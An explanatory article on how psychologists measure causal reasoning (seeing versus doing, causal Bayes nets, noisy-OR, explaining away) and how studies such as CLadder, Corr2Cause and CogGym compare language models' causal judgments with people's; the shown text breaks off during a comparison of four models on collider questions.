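# Do AI systems reason about causes as people do? Cognitive science tests of human and machine causal inference

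## What is causal reasoning, and how do psychologists measure it?

Causal reasoning is thinking about how one thing causes another. It includes predicting an effect from its cause, working back from an effect to a likely cause, and judging what would have happened without the cause. For example, someone who wakes with a rash might wonder whether last night's seafood caused it. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, she imagines an evening without the seafood and asks whether she would still have developed the rash.

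For decades, psychologists have measured how people reason about causes. They usually give participants a small system of causes and effects, ask for judgments about it, and compare the answers with those that probability theory prescribes. Since about 2022, researchers have given the same tasks to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, to find out whether they reason as people do. Both lines of research rely on a distinction between seeing, doing and imagining, and on a mathematical tool called the causal Bayes net.

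### Seeing, doing and imagining

A low barometer reading usually signals bad weather, but someone who pushes the needle down with a finger gets the same reading and learns nothing about the weather. *The effect of temporal information among events on Bayesian causal inference*, a study of rats, uses this example to show the limits of learning by association. An animal that had learned only that low readings go with storms would expect a storm in both cases.

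Statisticians write the first case as P(storm | low reading), the probability of a storm given that one sees a low reading. They write the second as P(storm | do(low reading)), using notation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Pearl calls the calculation behind it graph surgery. Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen (2026), in *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology*, explain that one cuts the variable off from its usual causes, fixes it at the chosen value, leaves everything else alone, and works out what follows. Pushing the needle with a finger cuts the link from air pressure to the reading, so the reading no longer carries information about the pressure. A randomised drug trial deliberately makes the same kind of cut by using a coin flip to decide who takes the drug. Education and health insurance normally influence who takes it, but in the trial they no longer do, as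 the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) points out.

People make this distinction without training in statistics. In *Seeing Versus Doing*, Waldmann and Hagmayer (2005) ran four experiments in which participants learned about a system only by watching it. Participants then made different predictions depending on whether they believed an event had merely occurred or someone had caused it.

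Imagining is harder to define precisely, because it concerns a world that never existed. Suppose a small fire starts in a barn, the sprinkler comes on, and the barn survives. A counterfactual question would be whether the barn would have burned if the sprinkler had failed. A sensible reasoner assumes that the fire still starts, imagines the sprinkler failing, and answers that the barn probably would have burned. She does not infer from the dry sprinkler that there was no fire, although that would be a fair conclusion if she had walked in and found the sprinkler dry. *Counterfactual Undoing in Deterministic Causal Reasoning* (Sloman and Lagnado, 2002) tested Pearl's treatment of counterfactuals in four studies. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, people follow the pattern in the barn example.

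The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows the mechanics with a gas grill. The flame equals the gas level times the igniter (1 if someone has pressed it, 0 if not), and how well the meat cooks equals the flame times whether there is meat on the grill. With the gas at its highest setting, 3, the flame is 3 and the meat is well done. To find out what would have happened with a low flame, we replace the equation for the flame with "flame = 1" and recompute. The meat comes out rare, but the gas level stays at 3, because changing a variable this way alters its effects and not its causes.

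Counterfactuals do not settle every question about causes, though. If Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a window at the same moment, and either rock alone would have smashed it, most people count Suzy's throw as a cause even though the window would have broken without it. Philosophers have built more complex definitions to handle such cases, but none so far matches intuition every time.

### Causal Bayes nets and the three basic graphs

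A causal Bayes net is a graph of causes and effects with probabilities attached. Pearl developed the framework in the 1980s, and psychologists took it up around 2000. Each variable is a point in the graph. An arrow from X to Y means that intervening on X while holding everything else fixed may change the probabilities of Y's values. The arrows cannot form a loop, so when two variables affect each other, as income and spending do, researchers usually give each one a separate point for each time period.

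The numbers come in small pieces, one set for each variable given its direct causes. In a graph where C causes M and M causes E, multiplying the pieces gives the probability of any complete state of affairs:

P(C, M, E) = P(C) × P(M | C) × P(E | M)

If each variable is either present or absent, five numbers are enough to specify this net, whereas an arbitrary table of the eight possible combinations needs seven. Once the table exists, the probability of any one thing given another can be calculated by adding up rows and dividing.

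Most experiments use one of three graphs, each with three variables.

In a **chain**, C → M → E, the first variable affects the last only through the middle one. On a lit grill, the knob sets the gas level and the gas level sets the flame. Someone who already knows the gas level learns nothing more about the flame by looking at the knob.

In a **common cause** graph, E1 ← C → E2, one cause has two effects. *Discounting and Augmentation in Causal Conditional Reasoning* gives the example of chicken pox, which causes both fever and spots. If we don't know whether a patient has chicken pox, seeing spots makes fever more likely, because spots are evidence of the illness. Once we know the patient has chicken pox, seeing spots no longer changes the probability of fever.

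A **collider**, C1 → E ← C2, is a graph in which two independent causes share one effect. For example, a blown fuse and a power cut can each put the lights out. When the state of the lights is unknown, learning of a power cut should not change the estimated probability of a blown fuse. If it does, psychologists call this a Markov violation. When the lights are known to be out, learning of a power cut makes a blown fuse less likely, a pattern called explaining away. Much of the research that compares people with language models concerns this one graph.

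The general rule behind these patterns is the Markov condition. Once a variable's direct causes are known, nothing else in the graph gives further information about it, except its own effects. The chain X → Y → Z and the common cause X ← Y → Z produce the same correlations, since in both X and Z are independent once Y is known, so observation alone cannot distinguish them. *Causal Structure Learning in Continuous Systems* explains how intervention can. If someone sets Y by hand, X changes if Y causes it but not if X causes Y. Being able to intervene also seems to help people learn. In Lagnado and Sloman's *The Advantage of Timely Intervention* (2004), participants who could intervene on a chain identified the correct causal structure more often than those who could only observe it.

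### How two causes combine: the noisy-OR

The collider shows that two causes share an effect and leaves open how they combine. Flu and alcohol can each give a person a headache, but neither does so every time, and headaches also come from nowhere in particular. A formula called the leaky noisy-OR captures all of this with three numbers:

P(E=1 | C1, C2) = 1 − (1−b)(1−m1)^C1 (1−m2)^C2

C1 and C2 each equal 1 when their cause is present and 0 when it is absent. The strength m1 is the probability that the first cause, when present, produces the effect by itself, and m2 is the same for the second. The leak b is the probability that the effect occurs when both causes are absent, so it represents all unlisted causes.

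The formula is easiest to read as a count of failures. The effect stays away only if the background fails to produce it (probability 1−b) and each cause that is present fails as well. Multiply the failures together, subtract from 1, and what remains is the chance that at least something succeeded. An absent cause drops out, because any number raised to the power 0 is 1. With a leak of 0.1 and both strengths at 0.8:

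| Causes present | Calculation | Probability of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 − 0.9 | 0.10 |
| One | 1 − 0.9 × 0.2 | 0.82 |
| Both | 1 − 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2 | 0.964 |

The second cause raises the probability by only about 14 points, although it is as strong as the first. This is because the headache is already there in most of the cases where the second cause would have produced it.

The same numbers can be used to reason from effect to cause once the net also includes how common each cause is. If flu and alcohol are each present half the time, independently, all four combinations are equally common. The probability of a headache is 0.82 with flu alone and 0.964 with both causes, which add up to 1.784. The headache probabilities for all four combinations add up to 2.704. The probability of flu given a headache is therefore 1.784 divided by 2.704, or about 0.66, compared with 0.5 without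 knowing about the headache.

The noisy-OR has a basis in psychology as well as mathematics. In 1997 the psychologist Patricia Cheng published a theory of how people judge a cause's power from data on how often cause and effect occur together. Glymour (2013) showed in *Psychological and Normative Theories of Causal Power and the Probabilities of Causes* that the theory implicitly relies on a noisy-OR for causes that promote an effect, and on a related formula, the noisy-AND, for causes that prevent one. Researchers choose whether to assume a noisy-OR, and in *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, Dettki, Lake and colleagues (2025) used an S-shaped logistic curve instead because it described their data better.

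### The net as a yardstick

The normative answer is the one that probability theory gives for an assumed causal graph and its numbers. Kolvoort, Fisher and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic causal reasoning under time pressure*, note that if the graph and numbers are true of the world, the inferences drawn from them are too. They define a reasoning error as a departure from what the graph and numbers imply. In this literature, "bias" means a systematic departure, in the same direction from person to person. It does not imply that the person is being foolish.

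How precisely psychologists can score causal judgments depends on what they tell the participants. Kolvoort and colleagues taught participants a complete net by showing them cases, 32 of them for the collider. The effect occurred in 6 of the 8 cases with both causes, in half of those with one cause, and in none of the 8 with neither, which matches a noisy-OR with strengths of 0.5 and no leak. Every later question therefore had a single correct percentage, which let the researchers exclude participants whose answers were off by more than 18 percentage points on average, the error a person would make by answering "50%" to everything. They excluded 15 of 41 people on this basis, so their human results describe people who were already roughly following the net.

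Other experiments give participants the causal graph but no numbers. *A Magic Act in Causal Reasoning* (Rehder, 2025) describes a typical set-up, in which undergraduates read that low interest rates cause small trade deficits, with a brief account of the mechanism but not of how often it operates. No single percentage is therefore correct, but some patterns must hold whatever the numbers are. In a collider, for example, the presence of one cause must not change the probability of the other unless something is known about the effect. Researchers can also search for the leak, strengths and base rates that best reproduce a participant's answers, and measure how much the best net leaves unexplained. This tests whether the answers are consistent with one another, so a person can pass while holding false beliefs about interest rates.

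People do fairly well by these standards. Ambuehl and colleagues, drawing on an earlier review by Rottman and Hastie, report that people's judgments generally rise and fall with the normative answer, but by less than they should. Their answers tend to fall between 50% and the normative figure.

Researchers disagree more about what a departure means. The participant may be reasoning correctly about a different graph. Ambuehl and colleagues give the example of jogging as a common cause of fitness and weight loss. Under this graph, once we know whether a person jogs, their fitness tells us nothing more about whether they have lost weight. But people also cycle, and cycling affects both. A participant who has this in mind will say that a fit non-jogger has probably lost weight, and the experimenter will record an error. Some evidence suggests that people can also appear to reason badly because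 a problem lacks a causal explanation. In a well-known puzzle, people estimate the chance of cancer after a positive mammogram and give too little weight to how rare the cancer is. Krynski and Tenenbaum (2007) found that people do this less when they are told that benign cysts cause the false positives.

Rehder favours a different explanation, in which people use the right graph but cut the calculation short. They imagine only a few possible states, starting with those in which everything fits together, and this skews the sample. Ambuehl and colleagues know of no account that researchers widely accept as explaining all the observed patterns, so people's biases alone don't show how they reasoned.

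### The main families of experiment

Nearly all the experiments that researchers have passed on to language models belong to one of four families.

- Probability judgments on a described graph: participants read which things cause which, learn the state of one or two of them, and rate how likely another is, usually from 0 to 100.
- Judgments from trial data: participants go through records of cases with and without a supposed cause and rate how strongly it produces the outcome.
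- Active experimentation: participants choose for themselves what to try, as with the blicket detector, a machine that switches on for certain objects and not for others.
- Choosing the cause of a particular event: participants read a story and say who or what caused the outcome, a judgment that, as *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning* (2025) recounts, shifts towards whoever broke a social or moral norm.

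### Language models, and three comparisons

A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text that produces text in reply to a prompt, which in these studies consists of a story, observations and a question. For example, Dettki, Lake and colleagues wrote a prompt about a world in which high urbanisation and low interest in religion each cause high social mobility. They gave low mobility and low urbanisation as the observations, and asked how likely low interest in religion was on a scale from 0 to 100. In direct prompting, the researcher asks for the number alone. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes out its reasoning step by step before giving the number. Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026) used both methods in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, and the choice of method can change the answers.

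Studies of models involve three comparisons that are easily confused. Researchers can compare people with the norm, as psychologists have long done; a model with the norm, which measures how good the model's inferences are; or a model with people. In the third comparison, people's answers to the same task are the human baseline, and the closeness of the match is the model's behavioural alignment, whether or not either set of answers is correct. Whether a close match is desirable is a separate dispute.

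An invented example shows that a model's distance from the normative answer can differ from its distance from people's answers. In the net in the table above, one cause makes the effect 82% likely. Suppose that people say 70 on average, pulled towards the middle as they often are. A model that answers 82 matches the norm but is 12 points away from people, while one that answers 70 matches people and shares their error. A model that answers 94 has an error the same size as people's, so a table of error sizes would not distinguish the two. But its error is in the opposite direction, and at 24 points away it agrees with people least of the three models.

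In real results too, a model's answers can fit a net well without closely matching people's answers. Dettki, Lake and colleagues gave collider questions without numbers to four models from 2023 and 2024 and to 48 undergraduates, then fitted nets to each set of answers. The answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024) correlated at 0.88 with its best-fitting nets, compared with 0.78 for the students. GPT-4o's answers correlated with the students' at only 0.63. These figures come from different calculations, the last being a correlation of rank orders, so the exact gaps mean little. But the nets fit GPT-4o's answers more closely than the students', and GPT-4o and the students still disagreed on many questions.

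## How is a psychology experiment given to a language model and scored?

In an experiment that Rehder and Waldmann published in 2017, students took a test at a computer. GPT-4o, whose answers correlated with theirs at 0.63, received the test as a block of text. Researchers lose part of the original experiment when they convert it to text. They also have to decide what counts as a similar answer, and that choice can make the same model look very human or hardly human at all.

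### From the screen to a prompt

In the 2017 experiment, students first studied three variables and the causal links between them, and the experimenters checked what they had learned. The students then answered eleven questions about the collider. For their 2026 study, Dettki and colleagues packed all of this into a prompt with four parts:

1. an introduction to the subject and its three variables, each with two possible states
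2. the two causal links, each with a short explanation of why it holds
3. the evidence, meaning the states of one or two variables
4. a question about another variable, with a scale from 0 to 100 for the answer

Each prompt contains only one question, so covering all eleven takes eleven prompts for every cover story.

Rehder and Waldmann chose weather, economics and sociology as cover stories because they expected undergraduates to know little about them. They also varied the direction of the links, so that some students read that high urbanisation causes high social mobility and others that it causes low mobility. A student with no prior views has to rely on the graph. A language model's training text probably includes a good deal of sociology, so Dettki and colleagues also wrote versions that replace the variable names with random strings such as "u8jzPde0Ig".

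Researchers must also choose settings that have no counterpart in a human experiment, such as temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of each next word is. At a temperature of 0, the model always picks the most probable word, so its answer barely changes if someone asks again. Dettki and colleagues (2025) ran GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini Pro (2023 and 2024) at five temperatures but reported only the results at 0, because these are the easiest to reproduce. The drawback is that a model then gives one answer to each version of a question, whereas a group of students gives a range.

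The alternative is to leave the temperature at its default and ask each question repeatedly. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *CogGym*, asking each question from 258 published experiments ten times. They also checked whether ten was enough. For Google's Gemma 4 26B (2026), extra runs barely changed the fit to human answers, which was 0.49 after five runs and 0.48 after fifty.

### What the prompt leaves out

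The students answered by moving a slider that started at 50, while the models gave their answers as numbers in text. Dettki and colleagues suspect that the slider pulled the students' answers towards the middle. The students' average answers spanned 66 points, while each of the four models' answers spanned at least 78 and GPT-4o's spanned the full 100. This difference may come partly from how people reason about causes and partly from the slider, but the data cannot separate the two.

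The students also had a picture of the collider on the screen throughout the test, while the models had to work out the graph from sentences alone. But the models received the full description with every question, while the students had to remember most of what they had studied. The students could also remember their earlier answers and try to be consistent with them, which a model cannot do when each question arrives in a separate prompt.

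One remedy is to give an AI system the original experiment. *CogArena* (Fernandez, 2025) has AI agents work through behavioural experiments in a web browser, looking at the stimuli and responding as a participant would. This restores the pictures and the slider, but the agent may then answer wrongly because it misread the screen.

Some experiments are difficult to convert. The format that Wu and colleagues use cannot yet handle tasks in which what happens next depends on the participant's last choice, which excludes experiments in which people choose what to place on a blicket detector.

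### Tests with an answer key

Many tests of causal reasoning in language models use a computer program to write the questions and calculate the answers, and have no human participants. Two of these tests, CLadder and Corr2Cause, both from 2023, shaped much of the early debate.

CLadder contains about 10,000 questions about seeing, doing and imagining. According to *RE-IMAGINE* (2025), each item has a causal graph, a query, a program that computes the yes-or-no answer, and a template that puts the question into English. Each question includes the numbers, so it always has a correct answer. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025), a thesis with a chapter on CLadder, describes the task as highly challenging for the models tested.

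*Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) found that recent reasoning models regularly score above 90% on CLadder, but also that the questions give away their answers. Suppose 40% of untreated patients recover and 70% of treated patients do, and the question is whether treatment would raise the chance of recovery. In principle one has to check the graph, because something else might influence both treatment and recovery. But in CLadder's questions of this type, it is nearly always enough to compare the first two numbers and notice whether the question is about an increase or a decrease, even when the question includes seven probabilities.

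To test how well such shortcuts work, Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a simple statistical classifier, on surface features of the questions, and it reached 87% accuracy. They then gave five leading language models the questions without the description of the graph and the background conditions, which should have made the questions unanswerable. Accuracy fell by 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Models that did well on CLadder did no better than chance on CounterBench, a newer test with similar questions.

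Clarke and colleagues think that the models most likely saw CLadder questions during training, but they cannot confirm this because they cannot inspect the training data of commercial models. They did show that training on just 2,000 CLadder questions was enough to raise the scores of four small open models from 2024 and 2025 (two versions of OLMo, a Llama and a Qwen) to above 80%. Before that training, the four scored between 52% and 64%, and guessing gives about 50%. A model might also arrive at the two-number comparison without having seen the test, since it is the right calculation whenever nothing else interferes. Under either explanation, a high score on CLadder is poor evidence of causal reasoning.

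*Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduces Corr2Cause, a test that uses no numbers or familiar subjects. The model is given a description of a closed system of variables and a list of which ones correlate, and must judge whether a causal claim follows. The researchers' program finds every causal graph that would produce the listed correlations and marks the claim as valid only if it holds in all of them.

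If, among three variables, A and B each correlate with C but are independent of each other, only a collider fits, where A and B both cause C. "A directly causes C" is therefore valid. If all three correlate but A and C become independent once B is known, the structure could be a chain or a common cause. "A directly causes B" is then invalid because the correlations don't establish it, even though it may be true.

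Jin and colleagues tested seventeen models available in 2023, including BERT and several versions of GPT-3, and found them close to chance. Accuracy would be a misleading score here, because a model that always answered "invalid" would be right about 81% of the time. Models trained further on the questions did better, but their performance collapsed when the researchers renamed the variables or reworded the sentences.

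That result is also out of date. Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation*, split each problem into a fixed series of smaller questions that follow the steps of a standard algorithm for finding causal graphs. Five models improved, and the gains remained after renaming and rewording. So at least part of the difficulty in 2023 was in organising the calculation, which the researchers do for the models in this method.

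Tests like these provide little evidence about whether models reason as people do. Dettki and colleagues point out that CLadder requires college-level statistics and a pen and paper, so ordinary participants would struggle with it. The psychologists' experiments need no such training, but many of them, including the 2017 collider experiment, give participants no numbers and so have no answer key.

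### How similar is similar?

Without a key, researchers compare a model's answers with people's. The most common measures are correlations, and these can mislead. Here are some invented answers to three questions, written as probabilities:

| Question | People | Model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Second | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| Third | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.23 |
| Highest minus lowest | 0.10 | 0.65 | |

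A rank correlation depends only on the order of the answers. It is 1 when the orders are identical and −1 when one reverses the other. People and the model both gave the first question the lowest answer and the third the highest, so the rank correlation is 1. Yet people rated the three events about equally likely, while the model rated one unlikely and another nearly certain.

R², as Wu and colleagues use it, does not solve the problem. They square the ordinary (Pearson) correlation:

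R² = [Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ)]² / [Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Here x is the average human answer to a question, y is the model's answer, and the bars mark averages over all questions. Doubling the spread of the model's answers multiplies both the top and bottom of the fraction by four, so R² stays the same. For the invented answers, R² is 0.995. Squaring also removes the minus sign, so a model that exactly reversed people's answers would score 1.

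Some researchers use R² for a stricter measure, so readers need to check which one a paper reports. In their 2026 study, Dettki and colleagues fitted a causal Bayes net to ten of an agent's eleven answers and used it to predict the eleventh. Their R² compares the size of the prediction errors with the spread of the actual answers, and can fall below 0. If we treat the invented model's answers as predictions of people's, this R² is about −30.

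A model's answers can have the same average as people's answers but a different distribution. Suppose that half the participants answer 20 and half answer 80, while a model always answers 50. The averages match, although no participant gave the model's answer. Wu and colleagues therefore also measure the distance between the two distributions. For ratings on a scale, they calculate how far the model's answers would have to shift to reproduce the human ones. Here every answer has to move 30 points on a 100-point scale, so the distance is 0.30. A distance of 0 means that the distributions are identical.

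A model's score depends heavily on how researchers obtain its distribution of answers. When Wu and colleagues asked the same question repeatedly, the models varied much less than people did. GPT-5.2 (2025) showed 72% of the human variability, Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) 38%, and Claude Opus only 10%. So for their main results, they asked each model to estimate how a group of people would answer. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, this reduced the median distance between the model's and people's answers on text experiments from 0.29 to 0.11. The lower figure measures how well the model predicts people's answers, and a model can predict them well while answering quite differently itself.

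Human averages are noisy, so even a perfect imitation of people wouldn't reach an R² of 1. Researchers can use split-half reliability as a reference point for all these scores. They divide the participants into two random halves and correlate the halves' average answers. Each half is smaller than the full group and therefore noisier, so a standard correction converts the correlation r between the halves into 2r/(1 + r), an estimate of the correlation between two full-sized groups. A correlation of 0.80 between the halves becomes 0.89, or an R² of 0.79. A single person's answers would usually match the group's averages less closely than a second full-sized group's would.

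Researchers can also look for qualitative signatures, such as explaining away and Markov violations in a collider. Dettki and colleagues measure each with a subtraction:

Explaining away = P(C1 | E, C2 absent) − P(C1 | E, C2 present)

Markov violation = |P(C1 | C2 present) − P(C1 | C2 absent)|

In the headache example from the previous section, where flu and alcohol were each present half the time, the probability of flu given a headache is 0.89 without alcohol and 0.54 with it. Explaining away is the difference, 0.35, and the Markov violation is 0. Signatures like these are less general than a correlation, but they show how two sets of answers differ and distinguish a model that shares a human bias from one that only ranks the questions similarly.

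### CogGym: 258 experiments and 50 models

Most comparisons cover one experiment or a handful. *CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) tested 40 models on seven psychology experiments. In September 2026, Wu and colleagues tested 50 models, released between April 2024 and April 2026, on 258 experiments from 100 papers. Their experiments cover everyday reasoning about causes, physical objects, other minds, morality and language.

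To convert so many experiments, Wu and colleagues had an AI agent draft a standard description of each one from the original materials. A researcher compared each draft with the original side by side and sent it back for revision until the two matched, which took about an hour per experiment. The team also asked the original authors to review the conversions. The same description produces both a web page for human participants and a prompt for models. The prompt tells the model that it is a participant in a cognitive science experiment and asks for an answer and a brief reason.

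Wu and colleagues calculated R² for each experiment and averaged the results:

| | Text | Images | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model (Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2026) | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| Human split-half reference | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Random answers | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

The best model matched people's answers much more closely than random answers did, but much less closely than a second group of people did. On the distribution measure, where lower scores mean a closer match, the best text score was 0.10, compared with 0.05 between groups of people and 0.28 for random answers.

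Among open models, whose sizes are public, bigger models fit people better, with a correlation of 0.81 between size and R² on text. Meta's Llama 3.2 1B (2024), with about a billion parameters, scored 0.10, while Llama 3.1 70B (2024) scored 0.48. After Wu and colleagues controlled for size, newer open models fit people significantly better on video but not on text or images. OpenAI does not publish the sizes of its main models, but their text scores also barely changed, from 0.52 for GPT-4o (2024) to 0.51 for GPT-5.2 (2025).

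How much of this applies to causal reasoning is unclear. Causal reasoning is one of five topic groups in the analysis, but Wu and colleagues show its fit only on a chart for Gemini 3.1 Pro, without giving the numbers. They single out physical reasoning, where that model did worst, with an R² of 0.33 on images and 0.24 on video. They also found that a model could match people almost perfectly in one experiment and hardly at all in another on the same topic, sometimes within the same paper, so the overall 0.59 is a poor guide to any particular causal task.

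Wu and colleagues argue against reading a low score as a sign that models are better than people. Only 11 of the 258 experiments came with accuracy figures. In those, people averaged 0.79 and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 0.73, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model's answers also tended to match people's more closely where its accuracy was higher relative to theirs. Wu and colleagues add that participants in most of the other experiments gave subjective judgments, such as how much blame someone deserves, so being "better" has no clear meaning there.

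This is reasonable for CogGym as a whole, but eleven experiments are not many, and the team deliberately chose tasks on which people do nearly as well as possible, which leaves a model little room to do better. On the collider, however, people make well-documented errors, so a model that correctly treated independent causes as independent would match the human answers less closely.

### Could something else explain the scores?

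The experiments in CogGym come from published papers, so a model's training data may include descriptions of them. Wu and colleagues checked for this by showing models the materials of 175 experiments, with identifying details removed, and asking for the title of each paper. Gemini 3.1 Pro named 29 correctly and Claude Opus 4.7 (2026) named 5. Closer recall of the title was not associated with a significantly better fit to the human answers. This is mildly reassuring, but a model could have learned a well-known finding, such as people's tendency to explain away too little, without being able to name the paper it came from.

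The human data also have weaknesses. The collider baseline comes from 48 undergraduates at New York University, who may not represent other people. Some samples are far smaller. Only 11 people answered one CogGym question, in which they saw the numbers 15, 39 and 35 and judged whether the same unknown program would be likely to produce 41. Only 18% of them said yes, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 answered yes every time because the numbers are all odd.

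Wu and colleagues reran 15 randomly chosen experiments with 521 people recruited online to find out whether noisy data or faulty conversions explained the low scores. The new averages matched the original ones with an R² of 0.84, compared with 0.62 for Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same experiments. So most of the gap is real, although it is smaller than the split-half figures suggest. In three of the 15 experiments, Gemini matched the original participants slightly better than the new participants did, but in two of the video experiments it scored 0.21 or less.

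The effect of wording is harder to rule out, because a change that a person would ignore can alter a model's answer. Clarke and colleagues found that deleting apparently incidental words from some CLadder questions greatly changed the answers. In 2026, Dettki and colleagues tested for this by adding irrelevant sentences to their prompts, some in nonsense Latin and some taken from another cover story. The models' answers became less consistent with a single causal net, and chain-of-thought prompting restored much of the consistency. Wu and colleagues gave every model the same wording of each experiment, which makes the comparison between models fair but does not show how much a different wording would have changed the scores.

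Finally, new models come out faster than researchers can publish studies of them. The four models in the 2025 collider study were at least a year old when it was published, and the newest in *CogGym* was five months old. Conclusions can change just as quickly. An earlier summary on the *CogGym* project page, based on 320 experiments and 35 models, described progress in matching people as largely stagnated. The September paper, which used a different set of experiments and 15 more models, reports that the match improved substantially over two years, though much more slowly than performance in mathematics or coding.

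## Do models explain away and keep independent causes apart as people do?

When two independent causes share an effect, a structure called a collider, people tend to explain away too little and to treat the causes as if they were correlated. Language models learn from text that people wrote, but most of those tested do not make these errors, even when their answers otherwise follow people's closely.

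### How much explaining away is correct?

The headache example, with its leak of 0.1 and strengths of 0.8, gives exact figures for a reasoner who makes neither error. In a group of 4,000 people, 1,000 have flu and have also been drinking, 1,000 have only flu, 1,000 have only been drinking, and 1,000 have neither cause. This table counts their headaches:

| | Headaches with flu | Headaches without flu | Probability of flu, given a headache |
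|---|---|---|---|
| Drank alcohol | 964 | 820 | 0.54 |
| Did not drink | 820 | 100 | 0.89 |
| Everyone | 1,784 | 920 | 0.66 |

If we know only that someone has a headache, the probability of flu is 0.66, as before. If we then learn that the person drank, only the first row matters, and the probability falls to 964 out of 1,784, or 0.54. It stays slightly above one half because alcohol does not always cause a headache, so the headache is still weak evidence of flu. If we learn instead that the person did not drink, the probability rises to 820 out of 920, or 0.89. The size of the explaining-away effect is the difference between the last two probabilities, 0.89 − 0.54 = 0.35.

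About 0.12 of this comes from the fall when alcohol is present and 0.23 from the rise when it is absent, a rise psychologists call augmentation. A reasoner who got only the augmentation right would still have a positive score, even if learning of one cause did not lower the probability they gave the other.

The Markov violation is 0 because half of the people who drank have flu, and so do half of those who did not. The measure ignores direction, so a reasoner who thinks flu and drinking go together gets the same score as one who thinks, equally strongly, that they exclude each other. People usually make the first mistake.

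The correct Markov violation is 0 whatever the leak and the strengths are. The correct amount of explaining away depends heavily on them, even when each cause is still present half the time:

| Leak | Strength of each cause | Probability of flu, given a headache and no alcohol | Probability of flu, given a headache and alcohol | Explaining away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
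| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.09 |

Weak explaining away is not always an error, because a participant who is given no probabilities may reasonably assume that the causes are unreliable and that many other things could produce the effect. A Markov violation can't be justified by assuming different probabilities, but it may be reasonable if the participant has a different causal graph in mind.

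The two measures are more useful together. A model that answered 50 to every question would have a Markov violation of 0 and might seem to understand independence, but its explaining away would also be 0. A reasoner who treats each cause as a sign of the other would have a positive Markov violation and might not explain away at all.

### What the students did

The human answers come from an experiment on described and experienced causes. Rehder and Waldmann (2017), in *Failures of explaining away and screening off*, compared people who read about a causal system with people who saw data from it. The 48 undergraduates whose answers serve as the baseline for language models only read the description. Each student worked with one of three cover stories and answered eleven questions about the collider:

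- three about how likely the effect is, with neither, one or both causes present
- two about how likely one cause is when the other is present or absent and nothing is known about the effect
- three about how likely one cause is when the effect is present and the other cause is present, absent or unknown
- three of the same kind with the effect absent

The students rated the effect as more likely when more causes were present, so they understood the basic idea. They explained away only slightly, by an average of 0.09, or 9 points on the 100-point scale (Dettki, 2025, *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs*). They also rated one cause as more likely when the other was present than when it was absent, which is a Markov violation. When the effect was absent, they rated the causes as less likely but still well above zero, so they apparently did not assume that a cause always produces its effect.

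Rehder and Waldmann attribute both errors to a single habit, which they call the rich-get-richer principle. When one thing in a causal system is present, people think the others are more likely to be present too. In the headache example, one such belief could produce both errors. Suppose someone thinks that 60% of people who drink have flu, compared with 40% of people who don't. That is a Markov violation of 0.20. With the leak and strengths unchanged, this person should put the probability of flu, given a headache, at 0.64 for a drinker and 0.85 for a non-drinker. Explaining away therefore drops from 0.35 to 0.21 without any further mistake.

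Specific beliefs about the world are unlikely to explain why the students treated the causes as related. In the sociology story, the two causes are high urbanisation and low interest in religion, and a student who believes that city dwellers are less religious could sensibly treat them as related. But the experimenters reversed the direction of the variables for some students, so a belief that raised the answers in one version should have lowered them in another. They found no significant difference between the versions or between the cover stories. These results don't rule out a general assumption that something unmentioned lies behind both causes.

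Other psychologists have described the same errors. *Explaining Away, Augmentation, and the Assumption of Independence* (Cruz, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) states that people tend to explain away, but less than the causal structure predicts. *Do Markov Violations and Failures of Explaining Away Persist with Experience?* (Rottman and Hastie, 2015) treats both errors as established by earlier work and examines whether they persist when people learn about a system through experience.

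The evidence that the 48 students made an error is stronger for the Markov violation than for weak explaining away. Nobody told them the leak or the causal strengths, and with a leak of 0.4 and strengths of 0.5, 0.09 would be the correct amount of explaining away. An experiment that set these values would remove this doubt. In the 32 collider cases that Kolvoort and colleagues showed participants, the correct amount is 0.40, so someone who learned from those cases and explained away by only 0.09 would clearly be doing too little.

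### Four models and two sets of results

Dettki, Lake and colleagues released their 2025 study of four models from 2023 and 2024 first as a preprint and later as a conference paper, and the results in the two versions differ substantially. The correlation of 0.63 between GPT-4o's answers and the students' comes from the preprint, and the published figure is 0.66. For Gemini, the change is much larger:

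| Model | Rank correlation with students: preprint | Rank correlation with students: published | Did it treat the causes as related? Preprint | Did it treat the causes as related? Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.46 | 0.39 | Yes, more than the students | Yes, more than the students |
| GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.66 | Slightly, in the opposite direction | No |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.63 | 0.68 | Less than the other three | No |
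| Gemini Pro | 0.37 | 0.76 | Yes, more than the students | No |

The results for explaining away also changed. In the preprint, Dettki and colleagues found that GPT-4o explained away the most, followed by Claude and then the students. Gemini and GPT-3.5 instead rated one cause as more likely when the other was present.

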